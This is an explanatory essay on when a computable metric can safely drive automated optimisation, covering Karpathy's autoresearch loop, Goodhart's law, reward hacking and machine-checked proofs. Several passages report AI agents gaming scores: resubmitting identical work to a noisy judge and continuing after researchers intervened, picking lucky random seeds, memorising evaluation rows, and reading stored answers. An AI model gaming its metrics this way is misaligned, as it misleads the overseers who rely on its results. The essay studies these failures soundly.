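# When a computable metric can safely drive automated optimisation

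## What a computable metric is and how an optimisation loop uses it

A computable metric is a score that a fixed procedure produces without human judgement at the time of scoring. Common examples are transactions per second on a database, the monthly bill for a set of cloud servers, and revenue per visitor to an online shop. A program can use such a score to optimise something automatically by making a change, measuring the score, and keeping the change if the score improved. Automatic tuning tools have worked this way for years, and AI agents that write code now apply the method to whole programs, often overnight and unsupervised. Whether the process can safely run by itself depends on what the metric measures, what it leaves out, and whether the same change would give the same score again.

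### The parts of the problem

A website that answers requests from a database can keep recent answers in memory, in a store called a cache, because database lookups are slow. A larger cache lets the site answer more requests without a lookup but leaves less memory for everything else.

The *goal* is what the people running the optimisation want, whether or not anyone can measure it. Here, the operators want visitors to wait less. Nobody can measure the wait of every future visitor, so the operators pick a *metric*, in this case the average response time over one recorded hour of traffic. Each cache size they might set is a *candidate*, and the sizes on offer, say seven of them from 64 megabytes to 4 gigabytes, make up the *search space*. The *evaluator* is everything that produces the score: the script that replays the traffic, the recording and the test machine. The *baseline* is the existing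 setting, 256 megabytes, which the operators compare with the other sizes.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) represents the goal and the metric as two functions over the same set of states. G(s) is how good state s really is, and M(s) is its measured score. The person in charge does not know G well enough to act on it, so they use M instead and accept only states where M(s) is at least some threshold c. In the cache example, s is a cache size and M(s) is the negative of the response time, so higher is better.

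### The loop

Suppose the evaluator first scores the baseline at 120 milliseconds. The optimiser then proposes 512 megabytes, the evaluator replays the recorded hour, and the result is 95 milliseconds. That beats 120, so the optimiser keeps the new size. One gigabyte gives 88, so the optimiser keeps that too. Two gigabytes gives 91, because the machine has begun to run short of memory, and the optimiser goes back to one gigabyte. The cycle repeats until time runs out or a person stops it.

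If s is the best candidate so far and s′ is the new proposal, the loop replaces s with s′ when M(s′) > M(s) and otherwise keeps s, without using G. This is Manheim and Garrabrant's threshold with c rising after every success.

With seven candidates, an engineer could try them all. Ten more settings with seven values each would expand the search space to 7¹¹, or about two billion combinations. Testing them all at one minute per trial would take more than 3,700 years, so the choice of what to try next matters a great deal.

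Keep-or-revert is a cautious way of making that choice. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that runs one experiment at a time against the current "champion". The designers accepted the slower pace because each result can then be attributed to a single change. They also acknowledge that the design forces greedy hill-climbing, in which the search accepts only changes that improve on the current champion. If two changes help only in combination, a greedy loop that tries them separately will reject both.

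### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy released *autoresearch*, a version of the loop small enough to describe in full. It gives an AI coding agent the job of improving how a small language model trains (Karpathy, 2026). It has three main files. The agent may edit only `train.py`, which contains the model and its training procedure in about 630 lines (Kahn, 2026, *'The Karpathy Loop'*). The agent can change the architecture, batch size and learning rates, so the search space is roughly every program it could write in that file. A second file, `prepare.py`, holds the data preparation and evaluation code and is labelled "do not modify". The third contains the human's instructions in plain English.

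The metric is validation bits per byte, or val_bpb. A language model assigns a probability to each next piece of a text, and these pieces are called tokens. For a held-back text of B bytes,

val_bpb = −(1/B) × Σ log₂ p(token | preceding text),

where the sum runs over all the tokens. The better the model predicts the text, the lower the figure. Dividing by bytes and not by tokens lets the agent change the model's vocabulary without distorting the comparison.

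Every trial trains for exactly five minutes of wall-clock time, excluding start-up and compilation, which allows about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred overnight. The fixed time limit allows large and small models to be compared fairly, though Karpathy points out that scores from different hardware are not comparable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the pattern's success to a "scalar and unambiguous" signal, since the loss either fell or did not, and adds that the short time limit stops any one failure from using much computing power.

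Reported counts of experiments differ because they describe different runs. Tan's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* reproduces the repository's plot and gives figures for a bigger run on eight graphics processors (GPUs). Kahn reported on a two-day run. An engineer writing for the technical publisher O'Reilly independently tried the system on a rented GPU.

| Run | Reported by | Experiments | Improvements | Share |
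|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository plot, one GPU | Tan | 83 | 15 | 18% |
| Larger run, eight GPUs | Tan | 276 | 29 | 11% |
| Two-day run | Kahn | 700 | 20 | 3% |
| Independent overnight run | O'Reilly | 40 | 9 | 23% |

The longer runs have lower success rates, which is expected if the easy gains come first. But the runs differ in model and starting point, and the twenty improvements in the two-day run may not include every change the agent kept, so the table supports only a loose reading. It does show that most proposals fail. In the O'Reilly run, 28 of the 40 brought no improvement and three crashed. A log of failures is useful in itself. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied a public contest to train a similar small model as fast as possible and noted that the contest's record includes only the ideas that worked.

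*Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* describes a session of 126 experiments in which val_bpb fell from 0.9979 to 0.9697, a drop of just under 3%. Karpathy then applied the improvements to a model twice as deep and measured how long it took to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, the 11% speed-up that Kahn reported. This is better evidence of real progress than the drop in val_bpb, because it was a separate measurement on a different model. The deeper model is still small, though, and METR warns that tricks that work at this size may not carry over to models hundreds of times larger.

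The independent run also exposed a weakness in the plain version of the loop. After some hours the scores stopped improving, and the engineer found in the logs that a linter, a program that tidies code, had been changing one learning rate from the agent's choice of 0.5 to 0.3 after each save. The loop was scoring candidates the agent had never proposed. Nothing crashed and the numbers looked plausible, and the error wasted about four hours of computing.

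The pattern soon spread beyond machine learning. Willison (2026) describes how Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, applied a variant of it to Liquid, the company's template engine. The agent's script ran the test suite and then a speed benchmark, and the resulting 93 commits made parsing and rendering 53% faster. The test suite is a *constraint*, a condition that a candidate must meet whatever its score.

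### Kinds of optimiser

The loop can use any method to propose candidates. Bayesian optimisation, for example, fits a statistical model to the scores seen so far and picks the next candidate where the model predicts a good result or is very uncertain. It suits problems with a modest number of settings where each trial takes a lot of time, computation or money.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by rewarding choices that raise the score. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) applies this method to Karpathy's problem. A language model proposes an edit to the training script and receives a reward based on the outcome of the run, or a penalty if the edit fails to compile.

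Evolutionary search keeps a population of programs and has a language model rewrite the better ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-known example, and METR cites AlphaEvolve's work on speeding up GPU code.

AI agents read the code and past results, form a hypothesis and make the edit themselves. Anthropic has run teams of these agents, working in parallel, on a research problem it chose partly because a computer can grade the outcome. Such agents have quickly become capable. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 autonomous runs by 18 models on a related training task. The best run, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record.

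Some critics told Karpathy that autoresearch merely rediscovered AutoML, the older practice of automating the design of machine-learning models. Karpathy replied, in remarks Kahn quotes, that the older methods were far weaker because they had no language model "writing arbitrary code". The important difference for safety is the search space. A person using a conventional tuner lists the settings and their ranges in advance and can at least check the list for trouble, but nobody can list every program an agent might write.

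### From measure to target

The same metric can be used for observation or as a target. *nanochat*, the larger project that Karpathy cut down to make autoresearch, advises developers to check several plots after making a change: val_bpb, memory use, training speed and CORE, a score on a set of language tasks. A person looks at all of them and decides, so a developer can ignore an odd val_bpb reading. In autoresearch, val_bpb determines the decision. This makes it a target, and the search will turn up any change that lowers it, including kinds that no developer had tried and nobody had in mind when choosing the metric.

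Economists met this problem long before programmers did. A central bank may notice that a measure of money rises and falls with spending. If it tries to steer spending by holding that measure down, banks and borrowers can move to forms of credit that the measure leaves out, and the relationship breaks. Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once "pressure is placed upon ...". He has since called this "a throwaway line in a speech" in an interview in Radix UK's *Big data*.

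The best-known version came later, in Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an anthropologist's account of audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern's example was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes less and less between students as everyone comes to expect it.

Strathern's sentence is stronger than Goodhart's, which describes only a tendency and concerns a relationship between two quantities. Read literally, Strathern's would rule out tuning a cache by response time, which often works well. Goodhart and Strathern also had people in mind, who learn about the target and change their behaviour. A cache does not do this, which removes one cause of failure but leaves others. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial), and only the adversarial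 variant needs a second party with goals of its own.

AI researchers call a related failure *reward hacking*, which means raising the score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Askarbekuly (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, places it among the "concrete" near-term problems that AI researchers listed some years ago. The paper also reports that people who scaled up Karpathy's loop saw Goodhart's law, acting on the validation metric, as its main weak point. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) gives an example in which an agent that should predict hidden labels instead submits each possible label in turn and infers the answer from the scores, without touching the evaluator's code. *Agentic-imodels* (2026), in which an agent writes prediction models that are meant to be easy to interpret, guards against this danger by telling the agent not to memorise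 the answers to the interpretability tests.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) uses the term "reward hacking" more broadly, to mean any gain on an imperfect metric that brings no matching gain in the intended objective. The researchers had agents speed up small GPU routines in isolation, then put the routines into real training programs and checked how much of the speedup remained. The first agent in the series failed this check in 55% of 38 cases, and a later one failed in 32%. Under this definition, an agent can reward-hack without trickery, by writing a routine that runs fast on its own but doesn't speed up a larger program.

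### What "computable" leaves open

A computable metric is calculated by a fixed procedure that needs no human judge, but it may not measure the right thing. For example, a script can count the lines of code in a program without error, but the count is a poor guide to the program's quality.

Val_bpb is a far better metric than that, but it can still diverge from what its users want. Between the second and third records on the *nanochat* leaderboard, val_bpb got slightly worse, from 0.74504 to 0.74645, while the CORE score rose from 0.2578 to 0.2602, though differences this small may be noise. The third record came from increasing the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update. In autoresearch, by contrast, halving the batch was among the first improvements kept, and in the O'Reilly run it was the largest single gain, because smaller batches fit more updates into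 five minutes. These findings can both be right, since the models and training lengths differ. The loop had found the best batch size for a five-minute run, the length at which the metric was measured, so someone planning a run of two or three hours would want to check it again.

The plot in Karpathy's repository contains a plainer example. In a Hacker News discussion started by simonpure, one reader noticed that the last "kept improvement" was a change of random seed from 42 to 137. The seed is an arbitrary number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the model's starting weights. The evaluator calculated the score correctly and the score improved, so the loop kept the change. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* lists this as a form of reward hacking called "seed cherry-picking". If the evaluator accepts a score from a single seed, an agent can search for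 lucky seeds and raise the score without improving the method.

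## The argument that a computable metric makes optimisation safe

People who leave an optimisation loop running overnight rely on an argument with three premises, which they seldom write down:

1. The metric tracks the goal. For every candidate the optimiser can reach, a higher score means more of what the metric's users want it to measure.
2. Nothing unmeasured gets worse.
3. The score is repeatable, and it still holds when people put the candidate to use.
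4. Therefore a candidate that scores higher than the baseline is an improvement.

The conclusion follows from the three premises, so anyone who doubts it has to doubt at least one of them. None of the premises includes the word "computable", and a script can calculate a score just as easily when all three are false. The argument is most persuasive in systems performance, where the metric is a benchmark result or the amount on a bill.

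The metric does not have to be accurate. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a score that overstates true quality by the same amount everywhere. This score still ranks every candidate correctly, so choosing by it does no harm. Errors matter when they differ between candidates, and in practice they always differ a little. The premises therefore hold only approximately, and the operators need to know how much of a measured gain might not be real.

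### How much of a measured gain is real

Write b for the baseline and s for the new candidate, and put every quantity in the same units. The score M(s) can differ from the real value G(s) for three reasons. It contains a measurement error e(s), which covers both noise and any difference between the test and actual use, and which never exceeds ε in either direction. It contains a gap d(s) between what the metric records and the benefit its users want. It also leaves out some harm h(s). So

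M(s) = G(s) + e(s) + d(s) + h(s).

Subtracting the same equation for the baseline gives

G(s) − G(b) = [M(s) − M(b)] − [e(s) − e(b)] − [d(s) − d(b)] − [h(s) − h(b)].

The two measurement errors can point in opposite directions, so together they can account for as much as 2ε. Therefore

real gain ≥ measured gain − 2ε − drift − added harm,

where drift is the growth in the gap, d(s) − d(b). A gap that stays constant cancels out, which is why Wahi's constant overstatement is harmless.

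Suppose the operators of the website with the cache test a setting that cuts the average response time by 12%. They measure gains and losses in points, each worth as much to them as a 1% cut in visitors' waiting time. Each test result lies within 2 points of the true figure, so measurement error could explain up to 4 points of the gain, which is the difference between two results. Another 3 points come from faster replies to search-engine crawlers, which don't shorten any visitor's wait. The larger cache also makes the site slower to restart after an update, which the operators count as a loss of 2 points. The real gain is therefore at least 12 − 4 − 3 − 2 = 3 points, so the setting is worth keeping.

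The operators then discover that the setting sometimes shows visitors out-of-date prices. The decision depends on how much they mind:

| Total added harm | Smallest possible real gain | Largest possible real gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 11 | Keep |
| 6 | −1 | 7 | Measure again |
| 14 | −9 | −1 | Reject |

With 6 points of harm, the negative bound shows only that the test cannot rule out a loss. Averaging more test runs might halve ε, which would raise the smallest possible gain to 1 point and show that the setting is an improvement. With 14 points of harm, more testing would not help, because the setting is a loss even if every error made it look worse than it is. The loop would keep the setting in all three cases because it compares only the scores.

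Searching makes the subtracted terms larger. A candidate can score highly because it is good, or because it has a large error, a large gap or a large unrecorded harm. A loop that keeps the highest-scoring candidates keeps all of these kinds, including those that were merely lucky. Suppose one candidate in a thousand exploits a flaw in the evaluator and outscores every honest candidate. An engineer who tries one candidate at random has a 0.1% chance of finding such a candidate, while a loop that tries a hundred has a chance of about 10%, and one that tries a thousand has a chance of 63%. Operators who estimate the subtracted terms from a few hand-picked settings will therefore tend to underestimate them for the winner.

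Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object to any bound that assumes a fixed cap on the metric's error, because a metric can be very wrong in situations that rarely arise before optimisation. They simulated traffic that included a few self-driving cars. The goal was short journeys for everyone, and the metric was average speed, which correlates with short journeys in ordinary driving. When optimised for average speed, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway sped up, but the cars on the ramps stood still, and the score on the true goal fell from about −2,300 to −57,400.

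Their own bound replaces the cap with a penalty for moving away from the baseline's behaviour:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (measured gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

Here r is the correlation between metric and goal under the baseline, χ² measures how far the new behaviour departs from that baseline, and both gains are in standard deviations. If r is 0.8 and the measured gain is 1.5, a χ² of 4 guarantees a true gain of about 0.4. At a χ² of 9 the bound falls to about −0.4, so an improvement is no longer guaranteed. When Laidlaw and colleagues added a well-chosen penalty of this kind to the traffic problem, the true score improved to about −1,150, better than ordinary driving. But setting the penalty from the formula requires an estimate of r, which requires some independent measurement of the goal.

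### Cases in which the premises can be established

Fitting a straight line to data by least squares is among the safest forms of optimisation. The candidates are all the lines y = a + bx, and the metric is the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points to the line. Unless all the points share one x value, exactly one line has the lowest sum, and a formula gives it directly. A given line always gets the same score on the same data, and computing a line does no harm to anyone.

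Even so, the metric tracks the goal only if the goal is to fit those particular points. For example, the points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4) lie on a line of slope 1. If someone mistypes the last value as 14, the best-fitting line has slope 3. The optimiser has found the best fit to the data it was given, but predictions made from the line will be badly wrong.

#### Programs proved equivalent to the original

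Speeding up an existing program is a more useful case, because the original already defines the right answers. Most optimisers check the answers with tests, which cover only the inputs they include. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found errors in 39.5% of the GPU routines an optimisation system had accepted.

Their alternative is to ask an AI agent for a faster function f′ and a proof that f(x) = f′(x) for every input x. The agent writes both in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs. The agent tries to reduce the running time, but a candidate counts only if Lean accepts its proof. Agents found faster versions, with accepted proofs, for 156 of 189 small functions. One of the original functions found the longest increasing sequence within a list by trying every way of taking or skipping each element,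 which can create 2ⁿ branches for n elements. The agent's version fills in a table in roughly n² steps and ran more than 4,000 times faster. The median speedup was 12%.

A written explanation is a much weaker check than a proof. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026) describes asking two recent models whether an optimised loop for drawing a fractal matched the original. All six answers were correct, and the quoted arguments looked plausible. But a reader could not easily tell where each claim held or whether the claims together covered the whole program.

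The proof guarantees that a rewritten function gives the same answers as the original, but its speed still has to be measured. Ye and colleagues also had agents rewrite 92 functions inside 17 applications. The new functions ran 1.86 times as fast on average, but the applications ran only 1.12 times as fast, and four of the 51 usage scenarios did not improve. The proof also doesn't show that the original is correct, so a rewrite keeps any faults the original had. These applications were Lean translations of programs in other languages, and a wider set of 40 such translations passed 87.7% of the tests that the source programs passed.

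People may also care about more than a program's output. If cryptographic code takes different paths depending on a secret key, an attacker who times it may learn something about the key. Programmers therefore avoid such branches, for example by using bit arithmetic instead of an "if" to choose between two values according to a secret bit. Both versions return the same result, so a compiler is allowed to replace the bit arithmetic with a branch. In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) compiled eight cryptographic libraries in thousands of different ways and reported secret-dependent operations to the developers of five. Compilers had introduced many of these operations, even into code whose source had passed formal verification against such leaks.

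One remedy is to add the missing property as a constraint. *EPSO* (2025), an optimiser for small programs that run inside the Linux kernel, uses a solver to check that each new program is equivalent to the old one. It separately checks that the new program follows the kernel's safety rules, because an equivalent program can still break them.

#### Machine-checked mathematics

In mathematics, the score can simply be whether Lean accepts a proof. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, explain why people can believe a proof from a long unsupervised run. The part of Lean that checks proofs is deliberately small so that people can audit it, and a reader needs to trust only this checker, not the model that wrote the proof. Repeating the check gives the same result, and a proof in a file has few side effects. The main uncertainty is whether the formal statement means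 what its writers intended.

Models exploit this. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a case in which Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks from a group of research agents because of a shortcut in a definition. In another study, an audit rejected 19 of 44 proofs because they used a placeholder that makes Lean assume a result. Lean can list the assumptions behind a proof, which exposes the placeholder but not a bad definition, because a bad definition changes the statement rather than the proof.

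Honest mistakes produce the same result. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) reports valid proofs of theorems weaker than the intended ones, for instance because something that should have been proved was included as an assumption. *AI4SLT* (2026), on a machine-checked library of statistical learning theory, describes three wrongly stated goals that several rounds of AI review missed and a person found by constructing counterexamples. The project now recommends that people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it. This is much less work than checking the proof, because the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter.

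OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, shows how easy it is to read too much into a checked result. The theorem covers fluids driven by an outside force. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that most people who speak of the Navier–Stokes problem mean the version without one. The checked Lean proof also differs from the written paper. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found an estimate that needs four extra derivatives in the paper and five in Lean. They accept that the theorem has been verified in Lean, but point out that this does not show the written argument is correct.

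They also give a simpler example, the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. A user gave a chatbot a faulty proof that factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for a Lean version. The chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Acceptance by Lean is therefore a valid metric for whether a theorem is true, but a poor one for whether a particular written proof is sound.

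### Legibility as a criterion

*When Can Optimization Be Done Safely?* (StrivingForLegibility, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a general test that fits these cases. It divides an optimisation problem into the search process, the metric and the set of candidates. The post uses the term legibility for the property of a problem whose three parts people understand well enough to be justifiably confident about whether the optimisation is safe. Ideally, someone proves that the set contains no unsafe candidate. Fitting a line passes the test, but searching over recurrent neural networks fails because they can implement arbitrary programs.

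*Safety data sheets for optimization processes*, a follow-up by the same author, recommends that developers restrict the candidates before the search begins, preferably by listing what is permitted rather than what is forbidden. For example, a thermostat that can only switch the heating on and off doesn't need a rule against starting a fire. Even with these restrictions, developers should still inspect the output by hand.

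Machine-checked proofs suggest that the test is too strict. Nobody can follow in detail how a large language model finds a proof, or list all the proofs it might write, but people can trust the result because Lean checks the proof it produces. They need to understand only the statement and the checker. This works only if the candidate cannot interfere with the check. Ye and colleagues run the check in a fresh copy of the code, so that the agent cannot alter the original function or add assumptions.

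Ye and colleagues observe that restricting an optimiser to predefined transformations also prevents it from finding gains outside them. A strict check on the final result allows a much wider search than a list of changes approved in advance, but such checks exist for few of the things people want to optimise.

The test can also give false confidence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a loop in which one language model graded code from 1 to 5 and another rewrote the grader's instructions. A script computed the metric, the average distance between the model's grades and reference grades. One rewrite replaced all the grading criteria with a placeholder. The script could not parse the grader's output after that, so it recorded a default grade of 3 for everything. Those 3s happened to be closer to the human average than the grader's earlier 4s and 5s, so the average distance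 fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop kept the broken instructions until a person noticed.

Every component had behaved as specified. The failure came from a few lines of error handling that nobody had regarded as part of the metric. A defender of legibility could correctly answer that the developers had not really understood their metric. But they had no way of telling that beforehand, so asking whether developers understand their metric is of limited use in deciding whether to start the loop.

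### Computed scores and model judges

When a script can't grade the work, developers often use a language model as the judge. This makes the loop fully automatic, but the judge can score work wrongly. Wahi ran such loops for months on contracts, legal compliance and code quality. In one, the judge compared an agent's reasons for objecting to a contract clause with a human reviewer's. The optimiser changed the agent's instructions so that every explanation began with stock phrases containing the judge's favoured vocabulary. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects did not change, so the entire gain was drift in the terms of the bound.

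Over four rounds, Wahi tightened the definitions and added rules to the code grader's criteria, but the grader's exact agreement with the reference grades did not improve on the initial 46.3%. Agreement rose to 51.9% only when a change in the output format made the grader write its reasons before its grade.

Agents can also exploit a judge that gives different scores to the same work. In a 2026 experiment in automating AI alignment research, Claude agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions were spreading among AI safety researchers. A model scored every submission, and the scores appeared on a leaderboard. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed. The agents had noticed that the scores were noisy and were resubmitting identical work until it happened to score higher. The researchers intervened, but the agents gave priority to their original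 instruction to maximise the score. A second run with a different model had a similar result.

*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) compared an AI judge with a computed score on the same answers. A small model, previously trained on rewards from an AI judge, made 128 attempts at each of 421 programming problems. The judge approved at least one attempt on 96.4% of the problems, but when a script ran the code against tests, at least one attempt passed on only 28.3%. Two thirds of the attempts were not valid Python, often because of one extra bracket, and the judge approved 61% of these invalid attempts. The result shows that a judge can miss a fault that a simple syntax check finds. It does not show that training against a judge damaged the model's output, because Fetanat could not establish the cause.

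When a script tests code by running it, the result does not depend on how convincing the code looks, and anyone can inspect the script and run it again. Despite these advantages, the script may test the wrong thing. Some of Fetanat's problems omitted the function name that the tests required, so correct answers could fail. In a separate run that supplied the names, the original model's success rate on those problems rose from 12% to 79%.

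A computed score also doesn't stop an agent from exploiting noise or finding the answers. In another of the alignment experiments, the score was accuracy on held-out data, and one agent made more than ten nearly identical submissions to try for a lucky score. Some of Wahi's agents found stored answers on the test machine and scored 47 out of 47. Without access to those files, the same system scored 68%.

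For work that only a reader can assess, Wahi keeps the judge but lets computed checks overrule it. Over about fifty rounds, the checks blocked or reversed 13 changes. A model reviewer had approved six of these before they lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

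## Metric validity: whether a higher score means a better result

The first premise of the argument, that a higher score means a better result, covers every candidate the optimiser can reach. People usually have evidence only for a weaker claim. They may know that the metric and the goal have risen and fallen together in the past, or that one deliberate improvement in the metric also improved the goal. Whether that evidence is enough depends on how much searching the loop will do.

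### Three strengths of validity

A metric M can be valid for a goal G in three senses, listed here roughly in order of how much they demand:

1. *Correlational validity*: in past data, higher scores went with better results.
2. *Causal validity*: changing the metric, by the means the optimiser will use, changes the goal in the same direction.
3. *Ranking validity*: for any two candidates s and s′ that the optimiser can reach, if M(s′) > M(s), then G(s′) is at least as high as G(s).

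*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) describes a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more. The teacher then makes the number of questions part of the grade, and students respond by asking questions that hinder learning. Asking questions had correlated with learning, but asking more of them did not cause more learning.

A metric's causal validity depends on how the metric is changed. A faster disk lowers a website's measured response time and shortens its visitors' wait. Answering every request with a short error page lowers the response time even more, but without giving visitors what they asked for. Testing the faster disk therefore doesn't show whether other ways of lowering response time help visitors.

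Only ranking validity permits unrestricted optimisation, meaning any search method run for any length of time. The loop replaces s with s′ only when M(s′) > M(s), so if ranking validity holds, no replacement lowers G and the final candidate is at least as good as the baseline. If ranking validity fails, some candidate scores higher than a better one, and a loop that has reached the better one will replace it as soon as it evaluates the worse one.

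An optimiser can pick the worst candidate even when the metric correlates very strongly with value. Suppose a hundred candidates have scores from 1 to 100, and each is worth exactly its score, except the one scoring 100, which is worth nothing. The correlation between score and value is 0.94, and the metric puts 98% of all pairs in the right order. Most experiments would also support causal validity, since moving from a score of 30 to 60, or from 60 to 90, improves the result. But an optimiser that tries all hundred will pick the worthless candidate because it has the highest score.

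The two weaker senses are enough for some purposes. A person who compares three settings and looks at the results can rely on a correlation. Under the bound from Laidlaw and colleagues, a correlation also provides a guarantee as long as the optimiser stays close to the baseline's behaviour.

### The four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law. The *regressional* variant arises because a metric equals the goal plus unrelated variation, so choosing high scores also chooses high values of that variation. If the two parts follow bell curves of equal width, a candidate that scores 10 points above average is, on average, only 5 points above average on the goal. Every inexact metric is subject to this effect. In this simple model, however, it only shrinks the gain, and a higher score still means a better result on average.

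The *extremal* variant can reverse the gain. Suppose the benefit of setting a parameter to x is 10x − x²/2, but the operators have only tried values from 0 to 2. The rule 9x fits those trials to within half a point, so they adopt it as their metric. The real benefit peaks at x = 10 and falls to zero at x = 20, where the metric predicts 180. Manheim and Garrabrant call this failure model insufficiency. Their other extremal case is a change of regime, as when a wind gauge reads too low above its design limit. Laidlaw's self-driving cars also fit the extremal variant, because average speed was a fair guide to journey times until the cars blocked the on-ramps.

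In the *causal* variant, acting on the metric breaks its link with the goal. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is an example from medicine. Many heart attack survivors have extra, early heartbeats, which are a risk factor for sudden death, and the trial tested whether suppressing these beats with drugs saved lives. It recruited patients with at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. All 2,309 patients first tried the drugs, and only the 1,727 whose extra beats responded were then randomly assigned to receive the drug or a placebo.

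The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) covers an average of ten months of follow-up. Of the 730 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, 56 died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The relative risk was 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and there was roughly one extra death for every 22 patients treated. Non-fatal cardiac arrests and deaths from irregular heartbeat totalled 33 on the drugs and 9 on placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final totals as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

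Weak drugs cannot explain this result, because extra heartbeats had already been suppressed in every patient the trial compared. A damaged heart may cause both the extra beats and the sudden deaths. Suppressing the beats would then leave the damage unchanged, which would explain why the drugs failed to help. To raise the death rate, they must also have done some harm that a count of extra heartbeats does not measure. The investigators discovered this harm because they measured deaths, the outcome the drugs were meant to prevent, in patients randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo.

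In the *adversarial* variant, another party exploits the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant tell the story, possibly a legend, of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India. Someone who breeds fifty cobras, kills them and hands them in collects fifty bounties without removing any wild snakes.

Whether a higher score means a better result can depend on which AI agent is doing the optimising. Askarbekuly gave several coding agents the same loop and an empty program, which they had to turn into software for detecting and segmenting Quran recitation. One agent kept to methods that should work on new recordings, even when this lowered its score. Another maximised its score by any available means, including memorising the rows the evaluator used to score it. Each agent behaved consistently across its runs. The memorising agent need not have been hostile, since its instructions had made the metric its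 goal. The experiment also shows that a metric's validity must be established again when the agent changes.

### Unhackable metrics and the search space

Ranking validity may be too much to ask of any metric that differs from the goal. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when it is possible in reinforcement learning. Write J₁(π) for the expected reward that a policy π earns under the true goal, and J₂(π) for what it earns under the metric. Goal and metric are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

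J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If no such pair exists, they are *unhackable*. This is ranking validity under another name, and it allows ties.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans some of three rooms. Each room has a true value and a metric value, and the robot earns the sum for the rooms it cleans.

| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Value in the metric | Unhackable? |
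|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | Yes |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | No: the attic alone outscores the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | No: attic and bedroom outscore the kitchen, but are worth 2.5 against 3 |

In these examples, a metric can omit or blur some details as long as together they matter no more than any single detail it includes. Changing the kitchen's true value from 2 to 3 is enough to violate this condition.

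The first row's metric was unhackable only because the robot had just eight possible policies. If the robot can also act at random, the metric can be hacked. Consider a policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. Its score is 0.5, but its true value is 1.5. A second policy cleans only the attic, 60% of the time, so its score and true value are both 0.6. An optimiser would switch from the first policy to the second and lose more than half the true value.

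The main theorem generalises this to any set of policies that includes a region in which the probabilities can vary slightly in every direction. On such a set, a goal and a metric can be unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank all the policies identically. The set of all stochastic policies includes such a region, so the only safe metrics over that set are trivial or perfect. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum does not help, because those also include such a region.

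When the goal and the metric are both expected rewards, each is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state. Unless both rise fastest in the same direction in the space of these frequencies, some small step raises the metric and lowers the goal. Any region of that space with volume has room for such a step.

Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite set of policies and any goal, some metric is unhackable without being constant or ranking the policies exactly as the goal does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this slightly by requiring that the policies' action frequencies not all lie on one line, because two non-constant rewards on a line can only give the same order or the reverse. The paper also finds that the guarantee does not extend to errors in a simulator, so an evaluator that predicts results with an imperfect model of the world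 may misorder candidates even when the set of policies is finite.

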